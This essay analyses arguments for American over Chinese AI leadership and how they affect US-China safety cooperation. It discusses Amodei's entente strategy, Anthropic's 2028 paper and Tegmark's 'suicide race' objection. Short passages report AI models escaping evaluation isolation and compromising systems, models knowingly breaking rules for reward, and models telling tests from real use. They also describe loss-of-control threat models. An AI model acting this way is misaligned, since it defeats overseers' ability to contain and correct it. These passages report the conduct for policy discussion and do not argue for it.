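# Arguments from political values for American over Chinese leadership in AI, and their effect on safety cooperation

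## Background: what the argument claims and what cooperation would involve

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many American officials, executives and writers hold that the United States should stay ahead, and one of their main reasons is that the United States is a democracy, while a single party, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), governs China. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) quotes a version of this argument from Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator, who warned that China would "program the AI with Chinese values" and wanted the United States to "make sure that American values are the values of the world".

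Sinema makes a value-based argument, which holds that a state's political values, and not only its interests, make its lead in AI better for the world. A more modest, interest-based argument holds that a state should lead because leading makes it safer or richer, whatever its values. Both arguments matter for safety cooperation, meaning joint action to reduce AI dangers, from talks and incident warnings to shared testing and verified limits. The United States and China would have to do much of this together, and an American who thinks a Chinese lead would be a moral disaster may not want to cooperate.

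### Origins, 2021 to 2024

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, made the argument officially in its final report in March 2021. The report, as The Washington Times (2021) described it, contrasted China's use of AI for "repression and surveillance" with a vision that "cherishes individual liberty". The commissioners also conceded that technology had fuelled extremism at home, and they warned against assuming that future AI would strengthen democracy. The report's chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* added that the United States could not counter authoritarian rivals alone. Later that year, the commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the case to a wider public in *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*. "The global technology competition is ultimately a competition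 of values," he wrote. He argued that only countries that lead in AI can set the rules for its use, so democracies must lead together through joint research, export controls and investment screening. He wanted to keep working with China on issues such as healthcare and climate change, but did not include AI safety among his examples.

In The Washington Post in July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to cement their power. He wrote that "there is no third option", as quoted in Ma (2024), *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Altman asked for better security against the theft of models, far more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. One possible body, highlighted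 in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), was a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither news report included his statement that such norms would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". OpenAI stood to gain from the infrastructure he wanted. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues more broadly that technology executives and officials invoke China to justify a build-out that most Americans dislike. Such interests are a good reason to check the evidence these speakers offer, but they don't show that the speakers are wrong.

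### Telling values from interests

Speakers rarely separate the two arguments. Project Syndicate, which first published Schmidt's article, introduced it with a call for democracies to "stand up for their own values and strategic interests". Writers at Brookings, a Washington research institute, likewise listed the stakes of the contest as the reach of liberal values, American competitiveness and national security.

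Someone who would still want an American lead if China held free elections is relying on an interest-based argument, while someone who would be just as satisfied with a Japanese or French lead is relying on a values-based one. The difference matters in a negotiation because a Chinese official can make the interest-based argument for China just as legitimately, and two governments that both want security can sometimes trade concessions. It is much harder to see what Beijing could offer an American who objects to one-party rule itself.

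### Four premises and their critics

To get from American values to an American policy, a value-based argument needs four premises:

1. The value premise: one state's political values are better than the other's. The value gap is how much better the future would be under its AI leadership.
2. The transmission premise: the leader's values will shape the rules that govern AI and the effects that AI has.
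3. The policy premise: the policy on offer would change who leads, or by how much.
4. The balance premise: the gain outweighs the dangers that come from competing.

Tomás B. (2025) attacked the value premise in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work; USG is the US government.) Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, complained that advocates treat the premise as an axiom, and asked what life a non-citizen could expect under each system. The question is fair, because advocates say their argument is about the good of the world.

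The argument's defenders usually answer by citing the CCP's conduct. Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, cite a state data system that uses AI to flag people for detention in Xinjiang, and count 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries. How much such facts settle depends partly on one's ethical views. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a fairly utilitarian view, which judges a future by the welfare in it, and finds some common objections to the CCP less decisive in the long run than they seem. It adds that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake. The difference in value between American and Chinese leadership also grows with the chance of lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes very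 hard to replace, because bad rule does far more harm if AI makes it permanent than if it ends after thirty years.

The transmission premise assumes that someone stays in control of the AI. Tomás B. doubts that AGI would serve a great power's national interest, but grants it for the sake of argument. Some people expect a loss of control, in which no person or government can correct or stop a powerful AI system. They reject the premise because a system that nobody controls would not necessarily have the values of the country that built it.

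The policy premise is the easiest to check against events. The main policy instrument is export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these rules, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. In November, BIS (2026) restricted remote access, the practice of using restricted chips over a network in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a licence when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China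 more than a set amount of computing power. When BIS announced the rule, it cited national security and American technological leadership but did not mention democracy, so the government's stated case for its newest control is interest-based.

US chip controls probably slow Chinese laboratories. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But this is one company's forecast for a complete cut-off, and it concerns the length of a lead that the United States already holds. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts that lead at six to nine months, and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The value-based case for the controls is much stronger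 if China would overtake the United States without them, which the forecast does not address.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Developers have a strong "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate a task, then train a smaller "student" model on the results. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The student does not acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and its developers still need computing power.

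Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A US official quoted by The Straits Times said Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Washington's view, then, chip controls leave China a cheaper way to catch up, but if the people familiar with the developers are right, blocking distillation as well might still not preserve the American lead.

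Critics of the balance premise can accept the argument up to this point and still object to the race. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a spiral in which American restrictions push China to build up its own technology and defences, Washington sees the build-up as a new threat, and more restrictions follow. The newspaper has an obvious interest in fewer restrictions, but the mechanism is plausible, and a serious defence of the value-based argument has to estimate how much harm such a spiral would do.

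### Three routes by which values might spread

Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, examines the transmission premise. He finds that American leaders have three different ideas about how AI might spread a country's values and seldom say which one they mean.

The most common account is that a country with a breakaway lead in technology becomes dominant, and its values spread with its power. Britain's steam engines and mechanised looms gave it wealth and reach, and British law, language and institutions spread with them. If AI works the same way, the United States can spread its values by developing AI quickly, without a separate policy on values.

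Drexel doubts this. Dominance requires a breakthrough that the leader can defend, such as a "takeoff" in which an AI system improves itself better and faster than people could, and he says that even many bullish researchers have grown sceptical of one. Chinese laboratories trail by only months, at a fraction of the cost. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Inventors also do not necessarily control how others use their inventions. American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralised, but the CCP, with support from American companies, turned the Chinese portion into a tool for censorship and surveillance.

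The internet example is the best of these reasons, because it would apply even to a country with a long lead. The closeness of the race is weaker evidence. A gap of a few months means little while progress is steady but might be decisive in a takeoff, so this reason holds only if Drexel is right that no takeoff is coming. He names no researchers and cites no survey to support that claim.

Drexel's next route is through encoded values, the political or moral preferences that training or regulation puts into an AI system's behaviour. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel sees no similar American effort, and he suspects that American products may be weakening democracy more than they strengthen it, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation. On this route, the number of users matters more than the quality of the best model. Cheap Chinese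 systems could spread Chinese norms across the Global South even if the United States and its allies kept a democratic lead, the gap in AI capability (usually given in months) that they hold over China.

The remaining route is control regimes, which are shared rules and institutions that rivals build over time because each fears the technology. Drexel's model is US–Soviet arms control. He expects whichever state designs and brands workable rules to gain influence from them, and he thinks the United States is better placed than China to do so because of its allies and diplomatic record. If he is right, someone who wants American values to prevail has a reason to negotiate with Beijing.

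### Forms of cooperation, from cheap to demanding

Cooperation between two rivals can require almost nothing of them or a great deal. One way to order its forms is by what a government would lose if the other side lied and whether it would find out.

| Form | What the two sides do | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials meet and explain their worries | Almost none; either side can leave |
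| Statements of principle | Leaders declare a common rule | Little to sign, a lot to rely on, since nobody checks |
| Incident warnings | Each side alerts the other to serious AI accidents | Some: the warning must be true, and the receiver must not exploit it |
| Shared testing | Experts exchange test methods, or examine each other's models | Moderate for methods, high for access to models |
| Verified limits | Both sides restrict what they build or deploy, and inspectors check | High, though inspection can replace part of it |
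| Verified pacing | Both sides deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities to gain time for safety work | Highest: a side that cheats could take the lead |

The US–China talks of 2026 have mostly involved less demanding forms of cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later listed its aims, which according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* include a direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of good practice in testing. In November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to a statement of principle that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI.

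Trust in this sense has little to do with approval. A government can despise another and still believe its warning about a runaway system, if a false alarm would gain the sender nothing. Inspection requires even less trust, since it exists for cases in which neither side takes the other's word. In AI, however, an inspector who can examine a model closely enough to confirm a limit may also learn how to copy the model, which worries the leader more than the follower. Drexel is skeptical of cooperation in the middle of the scale. In June 2026 he dismissed "bilateral red-teaming exchanges", in which each side would attack the other's models to find their flaws, as idealistic. Bessent's exchange of testing practice is a milder version of that idea, and it reached the official agenda within five months.

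### What the argument does to cooperation

Some advocates treat the CCP's values as a reason to refuse cooperation. When President Biden promised to work with "our competitors" on AI, Frederick and Denton, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replied that doing so would let the CCP write the rules and that cooperation on AI development could strengthen the Chinese military. They added that if cooperation needs a common vision of how to use the technology, the United States and China "couldn't be further apart". Joint development may well need a common vision, and it could help the Chinese military. But an incident hotline needs only a common wish to avoid accidents, and most of Frederick and Denton's evidence, which is about surveillance and weapons, does not count against one.

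Others want to secure the lead first and negotiate from it. Altman's article takes roughly this view, proposing a coalition of like-minded countries that would talk to China, and Anthropic's case for a democratic lead is the most developed version. This approach depends on a lead making China readier to agree. It may, if Beijing concludes that it cannot win, but Global Times describes pressure hardening China's resolve to catch up. A government that will cooperate only from a secure lead may also never judge six to nine months to be secure. The former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, instead proposes to outcompete China on the technology and work with it on the risks at the same time. The political scientist Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, would limit China's access to sensitive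 technology but keep some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers.

A last group considers political values irrelevant to the dangers that most need cooperation. Global Times argues this by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a security evaluation, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper observes that a developer's nationality does not remove such a risk, and proposes that the two countries start with incident reporting and with tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. This seems right for accidents and loss of control, and an American can accept it without thinking any better of the CCP. But it does not apply to dangers that depend on what rulers want, such as a government using obedient AI to watch its citizens and entrench itself, where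 the difference in political values is the main thing in dispute.

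## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has made the fullest case for securing a lead over China before negotiating. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long warned that a race between AI developers is dangerous, so he has had to explain why he wants one side to pull further ahead. He developed his argument in two essays and an interview between October 2024 and February 2025, and the company turned it into a policy programme in May 2026.

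### The entente proposal

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He concludes that democracies will have to fight for the outcome they want.

Amodei's best guess at how to do that is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, building more powerful systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use that advantage to achieve military superiority (the stick) and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its effort to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares the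 offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent.

He hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also hopes AI will weaken autocrats' hold on their own countries. Democracies could provide information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block, and everyone might carry an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

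A Chinese official could probably accept second place in a technology more easily than a plan whose hoped-for result is the fall of governments like his own. Even an admiring article in Arena Magazine, *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, described the essay as envisioning "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". The physicist Max Tegmark, who notes that the RAND Corporation also uses the name "entente", objects that such a race endangers everyone.

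### One AI power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to come close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, while American firms lost sales.

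Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the low cost was roughly what one should expect. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, which he generously counted as another factor of two. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier would therefore be on trend. The savings would not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend them on training better models.

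Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would certainly have the chips. If China could get them too, the world would be "bipolar", with two powers that had such AI, and China might then take the lead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. A temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of the two worlds came about.

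Amodei's distinction between thousands of chips and millions is the most useful part of the essay, because it explains how export controls could let some chips through and still work. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. A country can hide a purchase of that size, but it would struggle to hide one of $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The argument is weakest on theft. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on LessWrong, a contributor objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. Someone replied that a thief would probably still lack the computing power to compete. If so, the US would keep some of its advantage, though a stolen model running on a modest number of chips could still do a lot of damage.

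In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, the technology news site 404 Media quoted Amodei's passage about the unipolar world and called the American outcome a "dystopia" too, though perhaps the preferable one. As of late 2026, within the period Amodei named, neither of the worlds he described has fully arrived. Both countries have strong models, and the Americans are about six to nine months ahead.

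### Buying time for safety

Amodei says little about safety in the essay, but he addressed it a week later, when Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. He answered that an even race leaves no room for caution. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, calling their argument "absolutely correct". But he argued that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It can gain that lead by accelerating, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, which doesn't. He preferred to rely on the second method as far as possible, but admitted that the plan "may be futile".

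The size of the lead matters so much to Amodei because a pause for safety work would shorten it. A six-month pause would use up most or all of a lead of six to nine months, but would leave 18 months of a two-year lead. Amodei thought two years was the most that anyone could achieve, partly because other states would try to steal the models.

The interview also confirms that his argument is based mainly on values. He told Schneider that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path over the past 10 or 15 years. He did not want to keep AI's benefits from the Chinese people. He thought American companies could rent out their models to China over the internet for work on cancer drugs or energy, and block requests for help with weapons. In the long run he expected some form of international governance, and hoped that it would go better if the United States led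 in setting it up.

### The 2028 paper, step by step

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is addressed to American policymakers. Its argument has four steps, which need separate judgements because the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The argument begins with repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, which has limited how far authoritarian rule can reach. Powerful AI could remove that limit by automating the work. As evidence, Anthropic cites surveillance in Xinjiang and China's exports of surveillance technology, much as Frederick and Denton did. This is a good reason to fear what an authoritarian government might do with frontier AI, but a weaker reason to care about a lead, because a model a year or two behind the frontier may be good enough for a government to watch its own citizens. An American lead might therefore delay automated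 repression in China without preventing it.

A lead matters more to the military step of the argument. Anthropic says the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability in weeks rather than years. Its main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. A lead of a few months could make a difference here because defenders need that time to repair their software. Much of this would also hold if China were a democracy with hostile aims, so the military step rests as much on interests as on values.

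Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind them, it expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to hesitate over new rules. It adds that by 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests than American ones. These facts suggest that Chinese laboratories are less careful, or at least less open, but they don't show that a close race is the cause. A laboratory that has fallen far behind might take even less care as it tries to catch up.

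American companies also race against each other, and would keep doing so even if China were ten years behind. Amodei's answer, as he told Schneider, is that a single law can bind all the Western companies, while no authority governs both the United States and China. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed such a law, with mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Without something like it, a national lead gives individual companies little reason to slow down.

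The last step in Anthropic's argument, the transmission premise, is that a lead would let democracies set the rules for AI. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use, and that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. This step has the least support. The paper does not explain which rules democracies would set in those months, or why other countries would keep to them once China had comparable models. Drexel's example of the internet also counts against the premise.

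### Two scenarios and three policies

Anthropic illustrates the stakes with two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to exist. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and holds a commanding lead. In the other, it has left gaps in those controls and China is about even with it.

| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of models | US 12–24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | China only a few months behind |
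| Computing power | Gap widens; smuggling and use of overseas data centres become much harder | China buys, smuggles or rents American chips |
| Use at home | AI drives rapid growth in democracies | China puts AI into its economy and army faster |
| World market | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
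| Cyber security | Democracies repair their systems and limit Chinese intrusions | Chinese hackers gain access to more infrastructure |
| Dealings with Beijing | The US can press for cooperation on AI governance and trade | The CCP gains influence over the markets it supplies |

The neck-and-neck scenario is close to the present situation. China is still a few months behind America in it, and Anthropic puts today's American lead at "at least several months". The company's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking" America, but that doesn't happen in the scenario. China does well mainly because it adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply. Better American adoption might fix much of that, with or without tighter chip controls. The scenario also includes no example of a company skipping a safety test because of the race, although the danger of a close race is one of the paper's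 main arguments.

The scenarios leave out two other possible futures. The United States might tighten its controls and China might catch up anyway, perhaps with better algorithms or its own chips. Or the United States might gain a large lead and then lose control of one of its own AI systems. The more optimistic scenario is much less appealing to anyone who thinks such a loss of control is likely.

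Anthropic proposes three policies to reach the commanding lead:

1. Close the gaps in export controls, by acting against chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
2. Make distillation harder, by declaring it illegal in cases where the developer has forbidden it, punishing those who do it, and helping American laboratories to share information about it.
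3. Promote the export of American AI, so that other countries build on American hardware and models.

The case for tighter controls rests on estimates of how far China trails the United States in computing power. One analysis found that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study estimated that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. As evidence of gaps in the current controls, Anthropic cites an American prosecution over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access was aimed at this kind of overseas training.

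The paper also answers the Brookings objection that scarcity breeds ingenuity. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and experiments take computing power, so a laboratory that is short of chips usually produces fewer new ideas. Anthropic adds that executives at Chinese laboratories name the chip shortage as their main constraint. Anthropic's argument seems the stronger one for the next few years, but less clearly so over a longer period. Amodei conceded to Schneider that Chinese chips will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to end by 2030.

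### Anthropic's commercial interest

All three policies would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls limit what its Chinese rivals can build, rules against distillation stop them from copying its models cheaply, and export promotion finds it customers. In the commanding-lead scenario, Chinese firms have almost disappeared from the markets where Anthropic sells. Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic's main competitors are whoever releases strong models, and the controls would prevent Chinese companies from releasing them. Even his generous idea of renting AI to China would turn Chinese competitors into customers.

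Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives. In an article on *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on AI's dangers, the technology news site The Decoder reported that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the host put it to Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing".

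The best reply to such doubts is that Anthropic also asks for rules that would bind Anthropic. The testing law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would let the government block the company's products. He also told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. This makes it hard to believe that the whole argument is a sales strategy, although a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. It is sensible to trust the paper most where outsiders can check its claims, as with its estimates of chip production, and least where readers have only the company's word.

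### Why a large lead might help cooperation

Anthropic says it supports dialogue on AI safety with Chinese experts, and that the prospects for such engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The second claim matters most here, but the paper cites no historical case, study or statement by a Chinese official to support it. Still, there are two decent arguments for it.

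One argument is that a large lead gives a country leverage. It can offer or withhold things its rival wants, such as access to its models. It can also make its rival expect to lose the race, which gives the rival good reason to accept an agreement that ends it. The other argument is that a large lead gives a country time to be careful. A government that is two years ahead can pause for tests, share information about dangers, or accept a limit that slows it down somewhat, while one that is only two months ahead may refuse to do any of these. Leverage should make the follower more willing to cooperate and spare time should do the same for the leader, and an agreement needs both countries to be willing.

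A simple model shows what leverage can and can't do. Suppose the two governments could sign limits that remove some danger but freeze their ranking, with the United States ahead. Assume that both would keep their word. China does better by signing if

*p* × *G* < *D*

where *p* is the chance that China would catch up without the agreement, *G* is how much better off it would be at parity than in second place, and *D* is the danger that the agreement removes, all as Beijing judges them. If Beijing thinks it has an even chance of catching up, and values parity at 80 units more than second place, the agreement has to remove more than 40 units of danger. If a longer American lead cuts the chance to one in five, 16 units are enough. This is Anthropic's argument at its best.

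But a longer lead also makes second place worse, which raises *G*. If the CCP comes to believe that second place threatens its rule, *G* might rise to 200. The agreement would then have to remove 40 units of danger again, and the longer lead would have achieved nothing. So a longer lead helps only if its discouraging effect on Beijing outweighs the added fear of coming second.

In the model, there are also two other ways to reach an agreement. The United States could make second place more tolerable by sharing the benefits of AI and giving up any aim of changing China's government. Or both governments could become more afraid of AI itself, which raises *D*. Amodei's hopes for cooperation rested mainly on this second way. He told Schneider that a truly convincing demonstration that AI systems were dangerous to civilisation might "change the game", and he urged people who want a pause to produce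 that evidence. Such a demonstration could work whether the American lead was two months or two years.

### Why the weaker side might refuse

To Beijing, limits introduced after the United States has pulled ahead may look like a way to keep China behind. Anthropic's language supports this reading. In the commanding-lead scenario the gap is still growing, and Anthropic describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the lead attracts allies and the allies strengthen the lead. A Chinese negotiator would have to ask what could make the United States offer fair terms from that position. Amodei told Schneider that a leading United States could make "more magnanimous decisions". That is possible, but China would have no way to hold the United States to them.

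Amodei's offers to share AI have a similar weakness. When Schneider asked about Chinese firms that rent chips from Western cloud companies, Amodei said this worried him less than chip sales, because the owner can "yank the access" at once. An American company could likewise cut off a Chinese hospital or power company that depended on its rented model, and Beijing would dislike that control for the same reason it reassures Washington.

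The coalition that Amodei described in June 2026 adds a further obstacle to safety cooperation with China. Its members would share chips with each other, deny them to outsiders, and coordinate their work on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Ideally the whole world would join, and each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. That condition is reasonable for protecting human rights, but it could hinder accident prevention by leaving China, the only other country with frontier laboratories, outside the group that works on safety.

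The spiral that Global Times describes resembles what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, leaving both in more danger even though neither wanted a fight. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and with frontier AI they often can't. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could repair their software, and Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, reacted by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The company cites the remark to show how far ahead America is, but it also shows how a defensive project can look like a weapon from the other side.

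US–China rivalry in AI is a security dilemma only if both sides would be content with being secure. Military superiority is one of the entente proposal's goals, so Chinese fears of it have some basis. And if the CCP is determined to dominate whatever the United States does, American restraint would not calm it. Anthropic has some evidence for that view, since Beijing began its large programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls. China would therefore have sought its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have affected how urgently it did so and how willing it was to talk.

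Chip controls also damage goodwill. They harm Chinese companies immediately, while the cooperation that the lead is supposed to make possible comes later, if at all. The controls could still give Washington leverage in a negotiation if it were ready to relax them in return for something. But Anthropic proposes only to tighten them, and names nothing that China could do to have them relaxed.

Some critics would put cooperation first. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that only international cooperation can keep AI from making war worse. Amodei told Schneider that he too thought cooperation with China was worth trying, though he was "relatively skeptical" of it, and that if treaties made things 10% safer, "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He would build the democratic lead while cooperation looks unlikely, but his critics think that building it is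 part of what makes cooperation unlikely.

### What evidence would decide

The two views predict different behaviour, so evidence could in principle settle much of the disagreement. If Anthropic is right, Chinese officials should become more interested in limits as the American lead grows, and should offer more in negotiations when the controls constrain China. If its critics are right, China should respond to new controls by cancelling meetings, demanding chips in exchange for talks, and spending more on its own chipmaking.

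The little evidence available is mixed. Amodei told Schneider that he knew of US government efforts to send a delegation to talk to China about AI safety and that, as he understood it, the Chinese side had not shown much interest. Export controls were already in force and America was ahead, so a lead was not enough on that occasion, though a larger one might have been. The two governments then agreed to a dialogue in September 2026, when the lead was well short of the 12 months that Anthropic wants. This counts against the claim that a large lead is necessary, but it doesn't show that a small one is better, because the summer's AI security incidents had also given both sides more to fear.

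The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a better test, since Washington tightened the controls while the dialogue was starting. If China keeps attending and starts to report real incidents, the rule probably did little harm to goodwill, but if it suspends the talks and names the rule as the reason, the harm was large. Attending talks demands little of a government, however, and it may do so for show. A test of Anthropic's full claim would require offering a more demanding agreement, such as inspected limits on training, once when the gap was narrow and again when it was wide.

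Amodei's plan works only if the United States uses part of its lead for safety, and none of the three policies in the 2028 paper requires it to. One could also check whether American laboratories test their models for longer, or hold back more releases, when China has fallen further behind. If they do not, the United States is using its lead for something other than safety, and Beijing would have little reason to believe that the lead was ever meant for safety.

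## Tegmark's objection that racing endangers everyone

Amodei's entente plan works only if the leading country can control the AI it builds. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks it probably can't. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if nobody can control the most powerful AI systems, the political values of the country that builds them first don't matter. If he is right on both points, no evidence about the CCP's conduct can justify a race.

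Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work. The institute says no one should build it until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it.

### A suicide race

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects an American sprint to make China sprint too, and both countries to cut corners on safety. He thinks the likely winner is a machine, because engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He predicts an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother instead of the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hoped for.

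Most of the essay defends the claim about control. Researchers could control a system much smarter than they are by constraining it, or by giving it goals that match humanity's and that survive as it improves itself, but Tegmark says they are close to neither. Most of what companies call alignment trains a language model not to say bad things, which he compares to training a Nazi to keep quiet about his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

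Several readers on LessWrong disputed Tegmark's claim that the AI race is a suicide race. One proposed training a system on examples of human values before it becomes capable enough to outwit its trainers. Tegmark answered that this plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, which regulators demand for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. That is a fair standard for releasing a product, but the lack of a safety proof does not make a system certain to escape. Another reader, who agreed with most of the essay, proposed making AI agents check their planned actions against a written set of ethical rules, and concluded that the race is "not clearly a suicide race".

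Events since 2024 have made the danger harder to dismiss, but they haven't shown that it is close to certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to AI systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain a reward, and to others that can often tell a test from real use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. It assumes 15% for a wider class of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of control. If figures like these are right, someone will probably stay in control of AI, and it will matter a great deal who that is.

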